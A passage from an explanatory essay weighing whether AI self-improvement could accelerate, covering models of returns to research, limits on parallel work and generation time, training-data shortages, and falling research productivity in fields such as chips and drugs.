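Some parts of the process do have a nearby limit like the one on sorting. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel uses half of what the chip can do, better programming can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law also limits the gain from speeding up only some parts of the process. They therefore think AI is likely to cause "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on the parts AI does well and slows once the other parts make up most of the cost.

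### Jones's equation

Algorithms could have plenty of room for improvement and still improve more and more slowly, if each gain takes more research than the last. Charles Jones, the economist who later wrote about weak links, published a model of this process in 1995, and many models of self-improving AI build on it. Ord gives its central equation as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity.

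The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplication, which economists call the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is ½, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find, or the "fishing-out effect". Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

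growth rate = δL^λ A^(−β)

Doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve if β is 1, and lowers it by about 30 per cent if β is ½. With a fixed number of human researchers, efficiency keeps rising, but its growth rate keeps falling. Efficiency grows exponentially only if the number of researchers does too. Each doubling of research labour then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is the return to research.

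AI changes the result because better algorithms also create more researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute C, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Research labour L is then C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation Ord began with, with the exponent r now equal to 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the return to research is above 1 and growth is super-exponential. Growth is exponential if the return is exactly 1 and slows if it is below 1.

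A feedback loop alone is therefore not enough for acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers, including those designing the next copier at Xerox, trips to the library. But this helped so little compared with the difficulty of designing a better machine that the loop died out almost at once.

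The table shows what different returns would mean if λ were 0.6, AI did all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency took three months. It assumes that efficiency has no ceiling and that experiments cause no delay.

| Return to research | Time to ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 45 months | 152 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
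| 1.2 | 22 months | 34 months |
| 1.89 | 14 months | 17 months |

A return slightly below 1 rules out acceleration, but in this example algorithms would still become 1,000 times more efficient in less than four years. The time needed for the next thousandfold gain depends much more on the exact return.

The equation describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord suggests treating it as a rough lower bound, because an AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent and would presumably choose the best combination of the two. This bound still depends on the assumption that more researchers can speed up progress even without enough compute for their experiments.

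### Estimates of the return to research

The return is easiest to estimate when efficiency and research inputs have both grown at steady rates. It is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the inputs, where both are continuous rates (the natural logarithms of the annual multiples). For example, if efficiency triples each year while research labour grows 2.4-fold, the return is ln 3 / ln 2.4, or about 1.25.

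Tadepalli compared his estimate with earlier ones. The oldest, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho at Epoch AI in 2024, drew on computer chess. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on several areas of software, Davidson and Thomas Houlden on computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill on both computer vision and language models.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
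| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

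Only the chess estimate has a central value below 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse used this kind of evidence to estimate a "roughly even chance" that self-improving software would accelerate.

The result also depends on what counts as a research input. In the example above, counting only labour gave a return of 1.25. Suppose that half of research spending went on compute for experiments, and that this compute grew fourfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth rates of the inputs in proportion to spending, which would lower the return to 0.97 even though the research itself was the same. Few AI companies publish the figures needed to tell which calculation is more accurate.

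### Whether the loop is strong enough now

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so a return above 1 would not mean that progress is already accelerating by itself. It also matters how much a more capable AI helps today's researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put the two together in one condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

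They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute for experiments all seem to have grown about threefold a year.

They used 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency. The number comes from comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. The score rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles and by about 15 when compute increases tenfold. They assumed that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

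These two values give the 15 per cent threshold, since the condition holds if one extra index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which at exactly that threshold makes research 1 per cent more productive. With a return of 1, this is just enough to keep the growth rate from falling.

Cunningham and colleagues got their 9 per cent estimate by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. If a fourfold gain came from 16 points, each point contributed about 9 per cent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly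 a tenfold gain.

They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity. METR found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Faster engineering also speeds up only part of AI research. Both problems suggest the true response is below 9 per cent, which would strengthen the conclusion that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

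An error in the estimated return to research could reverse that conclusion. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research inputs had still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1. The threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and even the current loop might be strong enough. If efficiency had grown only 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise to about 18 per cent. Research inputs may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because companies have begun to use far more compute to run AI coding agents.

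Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow as AI improves. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models could do almost nothing useful in a laboratory. They also cite supporting figures from Anthropic, whose engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When the company compared AI with its researchers at making research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better research, but making research decisions is closer to the work that people had expected to keep.

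Other evidence suggests that AI agents soon stop finding improvements. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent of extra speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they had almost stopped making progress. The result comes from a single run on one well-studied problem, so agents may do better elsewhere, but it shows why a large early gain from agents could be a poor guide to later gains.

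### Acceleration that arrives later

The 9 per cent estimate applies only to AI's recent contribution. Tadepalli asked whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends in AI continued while compute and human staff stayed fixed. He objected to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Under such models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

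In his model, research consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. AI can do some of them, and people do the rest. Progress can accelerate by itself only if both of these happen fast enough:

- AI becomes more efficient, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers.
- AI becomes more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back everything else. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. A fast gain in one cannot make up for a slow gain in the other, so a constraint on either one is enough to prevent acceleration.

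In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but acceleration is still possible. Growth could not explode in Jones and Tonetti's example because people always kept the same 5 per cent of the work, whereas in Tadepalli's model their share keeps shrinking towards zero. He used METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in its tests to estimate how fast this share shrinks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do, so five doublings would leave about 1 per cent of it.

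He put the return from capability at 3.45, well above the required level of 1, but the return from efficiency at only 1.07. If the second figure were about 6 per cent lower, the model would rule out acceleration. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are poor.

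Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and its growth rate was by far the most important uncertainty. Progress never accelerated when that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, but accelerated in 85 per cent of cases when it was in the fastest fifth. Measuring the rate better would therefore do more than anything else to settle the question in this model, but wouldn't settle it in practice, because Tadepalli left out compute for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

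His result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' because AI may contribute too little for progress to accelerate today, but enough once it does most of the research.

### Dividing research among many workers

All these models assume that more researchers always speed up progress, even if each one adds less than the last. In Jones's equation with λ at ½, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times faster, finishing a year's work in about half a minute. Trammell (2026) argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. A second factory making the same product can double output, but a second research team making the same discovery adds little. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different parts of the problem at the same time and combine their results.

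Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and use what they learn in the next round. A good enough simulator of the factory would let them test many ideas at once, but somebody would first have to build it.

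He calls the tools and methods that let people or AIs work side by side "parallelization technology". In his model, the useful amount of research is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount this technology can put to use. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers but can find separate useful work for only 10,000. Adding another million would contribute nothing, but coordinating them well enough to use 20,000 would double the company's effective research effort.

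Two features of AI research make it hard to do in parallel. First, many calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more experiments but don't shorten each one. Second, AI researchers need different plans and need to learn from one another's results. They can't try everything at once, because even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, more than any computer could store.

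Whether the limit matters depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- It improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow. The limit then never binds for long, and the usual models give the right answer.
- It improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
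- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make growth faster, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Research inputs could grow very quickly. On the trends that MacAskill and Moorhouse described in 2025, cheaper models and more chips would let the number of AI workers of a given ability grow about 25-fold a year. Human researchers have never had to coordinate during such rapid growth, so the history of human research is little guide to whether AI companies could.

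AIs do have advantages over people as colleagues, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time gain in how many can work together. Being so alike is also a weakness, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. However, developers may learn to make AIs more varied than any human team. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent instead of more numerous, and the limit on dividing work would not stop that.

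Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but limits on dividing up the work could delay it. Hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, for a fixed period, and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Because every group would have the same time and starting point, the test could separate the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

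### How short a generation can be

Even perfect coordination would not make the self-improvement loop instantaneous. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described what would happen if it could. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed would become infinite after four years.

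Ord proved that a singularity of this kind depends mainly on how fast the generation time (the time one turn of the loop takes) shrinks. The times of all the turns must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are. If the nth turn takes 1/n² years, infinitely many turns fit into about 1.6 years, and even steadily shrinking gains can be enough.

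A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. Suppose each turn of Solomonoff's loop must take at least a month. The first five turns still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, making computers 32 times faster after 46.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it and every later turn now take a month. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without the minimum, computers are only 64 times faster than at the start.

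But they double in speed every month from then on, or about 4,000-fold a year. By the end of the fifth year they are about 260,000 times faster than at the start. The minimum makes growth exponential again instead of super-exponential, at 24 times the original pace.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might begin with progress at the human pace, then speed up, and finally level off near a ceiling. The example covers the middle stage. A one-month minimum is only an illustration, because real loops take anywhere from seconds to decades. Ord thinks it would help if AI companies reported how long their loops take, especially for pre-training and training with rewards, because a rising growth rate alone can't show whether a singularity is possible.

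In this example, the height of the ceiling matters more than the minimum time. If computers could become only ten times faster, they would reach that limit by month 45, before the one-month minimum had any effect. If they could become a million times faster, they would reach that limit by about month 62, even with the minimum.

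## Training data

Hartmann's premise about data was that a model can't learn what its data doesn't contain. In the comments on his essay he gave the example of MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits that researchers use for testing. Training on MNIST with infinite compute would produce a model hardly better than the best existing ones, and it would still have learned about nothing except digits. He also believed that AI companies were already training on most of what people had written. If both claims are right, models would gain little from extra compute.

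The first claim is too strong if taken literally, since every generation of humans has learned things that nobody taught it. The commenter blueberry described how people got from identifying plants to quantum physics over many generations, by building on earlier knowledge, gathering new information and testing their ideas. A learner can go beyond its data, but it needs another source of information, which may be slow.

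### How much data a model needs

Until 2022, developers mostly spent extra compute on larger models and kept the amount of training text about the same. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It found that developers who double a model's size should also double the number of training tokens. DeepMind tested this by building Chinchilla, which used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters and four times as much training data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

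The DeepMind researchers summarised their results in a formula, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If N grows without limit, the second term vanishes, but the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β. A fixed dataset therefore sets a floor that no amount of compute can lower, which is Hartmann's premise in mathematical form.

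According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), α and β are about equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. If both are 0.35, ten times as much data cuts the formula's data term by 55 per cent. Hartmann guessed that developers had used a tenth of all text. If so, using the rest would reduce the term by that amount, and then the gains from more data would end.

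But the formula applies only to one way of training on one kind of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the data. Many developers now go far beyond that ratio because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This uses up text faster. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained at almost 100 times the recommended ratio.

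### When the text runs out

In June 2023 Hartmann cited a forecast by Epoch AI that high-quality text would run out the following year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made that forecast in the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022). In their 2024 revision, they expected the largest training runs to use all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

Google's index covered an estimated 250 billion pages, which together held roughly 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Research in 2023 found that models could learn more from carefully filtered web pages than from hand-picked sources, but developers could keep only 10 to 40 per cent of the text. Research that year also found that training on the same text several times could be worth up to about five times as much data. Together, these two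 adjustments reduced the estimate to the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets then held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years.

Because demand was growing exponentially, doubling the stock would delay the shortage by less than ten months. Private messages and closed social media platforms might bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues expected this to add only about a year and a half, and using this data would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

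The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues concerned human text. They thought developers would probably turn to other data before that text ran out, so the forecast did not imply that AI progress would then stop. Some leading companies keep the size of their datasets secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close the shortage is now.

### What developers use instead

One alternative is synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves. It is plentiful, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024. But when models train repeatedly on their own output, that output can become increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

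Synthetic data works best when a computer can check it. An AI can write many mathematics problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass the check. The next model then trains on better answers than the last one usually gave. The checker supplies the new information, so the model can improve without new human text. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes synthetic data as fairly effective for mathematics and coding.

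Reinforcement learning also relies on checking. An AI acts in a virtual environment, such as a game or software project, and a program checks the results and rewards good ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, mastered chess this way in four hours. Companies have since built many such environments for language models.

Developers also pay experts to produce examples of their work for AI to train on. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models. By mid-2026 Mercor, which supplies such experts, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year, although part of that came from customers other than the leading AI companies.

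Outsiders can't easily measure how much ability all this data adds. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, and few published scaling laws for reinforcement learning. According to Transformer, companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and some people guess that generating data takes about 20 per cent of the companies' compute. The spending shows that companies expect a return, but not how large the return is or how long it will last.

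Better data may also explain much of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* likewise calls research on data the foundation of algorithmic progress. If this is right, the estimated returns to AI research depend partly on a continuing supply of better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time gain, but that the supply of post-training data can keep growing and that AI may be able to produce more of it.

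For now, human experts limit that supply. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI companies, told Transformer that environments for defending models against attack require skilled attackers, and there are only so many of them to hire. He said working too fast would "just produce slop".

### Davidson's three kinds of shortage

In September 2026 Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied compute bottlenecks, turned to data in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguished three kinds of shortage:

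- A shortage of quantity means that developers need more data of a kind they already have, such as more encyclopedia articles.
- A shortage of quality means that they need data showing the same skills at a higher level, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
- A shortage of coverage means that their data leaves out some skills altogether. A collection of finished spreadsheets, for example, does not show how anyone built them.

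Davidson expected different shortages to matter at different times:

| Phase | What may run short | Davidson's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do AI research | Quantity and quality for pre-training, and coverage of skills such as research taste | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Quality above the human level, and coverage of newly invented methods | Slower progress that still accelerates |
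| AI spreads through the economy | Coverage of thousands of different jobs | AI learns most work in competitive industries within a year |

He did not expect the quantity of training data to be a problem during a software intelligence explosion. Forecasts of an explosion assume that AI will need less compute and less data to reach the same ability. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. With the stock of chips fixed, a model could not train on vastly more data anyway.

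Data quality is harder to replace. Today developers filter out bad text, record experts at work, and build training tasks from software people have written. These methods bring data closer to what Davidson calls the "human-quality ceiling", the best data developers can easily get from human experts and the things humans have made. This ceiling is higher than the quality of a good undergraduate's demonstrations but lower than that of a superintelligence's would be.

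To go above the ceiling, AI must produce better examples than any it has seen. One way is to let a model think about each problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same quality quickly. This takes time and scarce compute. Davidson thinks this method will work because people and AI systems can often set a problem and check the answer without being able to solve it. Human experts already build environments in which AI finds solutions no person could have produced. But he expects quality to become harder to improve above the ceiling.

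Davidson calls the other obstacle the "paradigm tax". It would begin when an AI company could make about as much research progress with only AI as with only human researchers. By then AI would be faster and more knowledgeable than people, but he expects it still to have much worse sample efficiency, needing far more data to learn a skill. Today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it.

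If AI invented a successor to the transformer, there would be no large collection of examples showing how to use it. AI could write a paper about its invention, but it learns so inefficiently that a few papers would not be enough to teach it the new method. It might therefore match humans at using old methods but be worse than them at using the ones it invented. To close this gap, a company would have to generate a large and varied set of examples or improve the way its AI learns. It could also keep using familiar methods, but it would then miss out on better ones.

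Davidson argues that progress could accelerate despite both obstacles. Suppose that without them AI would take 4 months to get from the human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each step take 50 per cent longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

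### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson's conclusion assumes that data problems slow every step by about the same proportion. If they instead made the first step 50 per cent longer and the second step six times as long, both would take six months and progress would no longer accelerate. In his example, progress would still accelerate as long as the slowdown factor grew less than fourfold from the first step to the second, which is a wide margin.

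The margin is much narrower if acceleration starts out weak. In the earlier example with a return to research of 1.2, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. A handicap that grew by about 7 per cent with each doubling would cancel the acceleration.

The lack of human data could delay later steps above the ceiling more than earlier ones, although Davidson expects the handicap to stay the same because none of these steps can draw on human data. Checking answers may get harder as AI's work moves further beyond what people can judge. The first new methods may also resemble the transformer enough for human textbooks to remain useful, while later ones may not.

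This handicap could also shrink. An AI that learned more efficiently would need fewer examples of each new method, and thousands of copies could practise it at the same time. Davidson describes the handicap inconsistently. In his summary, every new paradigm brings the same handicap, but in the main text companies overcome it once, by improving learning until AI can master methods that no human has described. The second version supports his conclusion better, because removing the handicap makes later steps faster relative to earlier ones.

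In a footnote, Davidson also considers the possibility that improving data gets gradually harder as it approaches the human ceiling. Recent progress would then already include some slowing. That slowing would end once AI passed the ceiling, and progress would accelerate more than current forecasts imply. He thinks a one-time slowdown at the ceiling is more likely. But he adds that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small. Researchers could check this field by field, and the results would be better evidence than either model.

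A reader of the article doubted that acceleration could begin before AI learned about as efficiently as people do. Choosing promising ideas takes experience, and in a fast-changing field a researcher has to gain that experience from few examples. Davidson partly answers this by saying that people would keep doing such work at first, and that AI without human help could manage by testing constantly and thinking for a very long time. But as long as people did this work, it could slow everything else, as in Tadepalli's model.

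### Reed's case for real-world experience

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the most serious shortage lies outside the data centre. His *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that outdoes people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself in isolation might keep raising its test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

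Reed thinks AI gets good at the tasks it can practise, and that for most tasks, AI companies have no record of anyone doing them. Programming is an exception because the internet contains the programs themselves. For running a company or winning an election, it contains mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from such text to learning chess from commentary instead of games. He argues that even extremely efficient learning cannot make up for missing data.

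Reed cites how companies build training environments as evidence that AI does not transfer skills well. At Mechanize, which supplies these environments, an engineer spends about a week on one that corrects a single failure in a leading model. If reinforcement learning produced broad abilities, Reed would expect AI companies to have shown this by now.

Reed thinks simulations would not fill the gap, because an AI that does not understand a task cannot tell whether it is getting better at it. Even in programming, where checking is relatively easy, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on the SWE-bench test. He also argues, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's ideas about markets, that some information, such as which products people will buy, does not exist until people choose, so no simulator could contain it.

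Davidson replies that a trained model differs from the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. AI researchers could develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software or playing an online game. The finished system would still need data about real jobs, but perhaps no more than a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would collect more than 300 years of experience.

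Reed doubts that researchers could identify the best learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Businesses might also refuse to hand over the data. Davidson considers this a bigger uncertainty than how long the recording would take, because exclusive knowledge protects many companies from their competitors. He expects AI companies to overcome this reluctance by paying very high prices, or by training a separate AI for each business and keeping it from competitors.

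Reed's argument from missing data is weaker than he suggests. A new employee also starts with no record of doing the job, and often learns it within months. An AI that learned equally well would still need real-world experience, as Reed says, but the delay could be short. The human brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but neither side has direct evidence on whether AI researchers could achieve it using digital tasks alone.

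Reed also objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion itself. He told Transformer that AI research depends on many skills that people learn through experience, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he suspects that AI companies would need months of recordings and that their first attempt to use them would fail. Many such delays could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

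The TSMC example is a weak objection to a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. AI companies can also observe their own researchers, so they have better access to data about AI research than about almost any other work. The objection is stronger for decisions that researchers rarely get to make. If a training run takes months, a company learns the results of only a few such decisions each year, and recording more of its researchers' work can't speed that up.

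### Narrow and broad capabilities

Reed could be right about most work even if AI research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen. They divide AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help it improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help it do other economically valuable work. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate no matter how slowly the broad ones improve.

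Broad capabilities accelerate as well only if enough of the progress carries over to them:

strength of the research loop + change in carry-over > 1

The first term is the elasticity that determines whether algorithmic progress accelerates by itself. The second term is the percentage change in carry-over for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Carry-over is the percentage gain in broad capability that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency brings.

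Suppose the first term is 1.2, so that algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If carry-over shrinks by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the sum is 0.9, and the growth of broad capability slows. If carry-over starts at 0.3 and shrinks at this rate, broad capability can never exceed about 2.7 times its starting level, however efficient algorithms become. Carry-over might shrink because data about practical work is missing. A lack of data could then impose a nearby ceiling, of the kind Hartmann predicted, on work such as managing a company, while AI kept getting better at AI research.

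In practice, the division would be less sharp. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to extend to other work that computers can check easily, including much of mathematics and programming. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and help chemists find new materials while messier fields advanced slowly. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration of all capabilities. But a narrow system might also discover an algorithm that lets AI learn efficiently while it works, and broad capabilities could then catch up quickly. Davidson expects AI to find such an algorithm during a software intelligence explosion, while Reed doubts that an AI cut off from the world could tell a good one from a bad one.

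## Scientific knowledge and physical experiments

An AI that has learned everything people have written can only go further by discovering something new. Hartmann expected this to be slow because discoveries keep getting harder to make and someone has to test each new idea in the physical world, which takes time. Economists have measured the growing difficulty of discovery in detail. But testing time may be the harder problem for AI, because the extra research effort it can supply won't make cells grow faster.

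### More effort for each advance

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, examined how much research it takes to keep different technologies improving. They defined research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever the researchers are working on, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a cornfield. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving exponentially, but research productivity fell in almost all the fields studied.

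| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

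The crop figures include only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity fell less, and for cotton it rose slightly.

Thorstad's semiconductor figure comes from this work, but the size of the fall depends on which companies' spending is included. It is 8-fold on the most cautious measure and about 350-fold if only Intel is included.

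These results show that exponential growth takes more and more effort, but they don't show that ideas are running out. In this method, an idea is something that raises a quantity by a fixed percentage. Suppose a team of fixed size adds one bushel an acre to corn yields every year. Yields grow by 2 per cent when they are at 50 bushels and by 1 per cent when they are at 100, so the team's measured productivity halves even though it adds as much corn as before. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

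Based on the chip figures, if companies had kept their research at the 1971 level, and if research productivity depends only on how advanced chips already are, transistor counts would have grown a little over 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of about 3 million-fold. By then they would have been doubling only every eight years or so, but they would have kept growing without a ceiling.

Researchers also disagree about whether ideas are the problem. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms' average growth declined after accounting for growth in patents. This suggests that firms still find ideas as easily as before but something else has weakened their growth. However, patents are an imperfect measure because a patent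 can cover a breakthrough or a minor adjustment.

The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find, but points out that people also get better at finding them. It suggests that the second effect has usually been stronger, because economic growth has accelerated over the long run.

AI could increase research effort far faster than any past expansion of science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that period. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about 10 million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. If research consisted only of thinking, this growth would more than offset falling research productivity. But research also requires laboratory equipment, physical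 work and experiments that must be done in sequence.

### Eroom's law

Drug development shows how research can get less productive even as its tools improve. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Over the same period, many of the industry's methods became far cheaper or more powerful. For example, the cost of reading DNA fell even faster than the cost of computing.

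Scannell explains the decline partly by the industry's past success. When the patent on a good drug expires, copies become available, often at about a tenth of the branded price. Any new drug for the same disease then has to be better than one that is already effective and cheap, so companies move on to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

These diseases are also harder to study in a laboratory. Before companies test a drug in patients, they try it on animals, cells or computer models. Such tests worked well for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, but they are poor at predicting which drugs will help people with Alzheimer's or advanced cancers. Scannell argues that the accuracy of these tests matters more than how many drugs a company can test.

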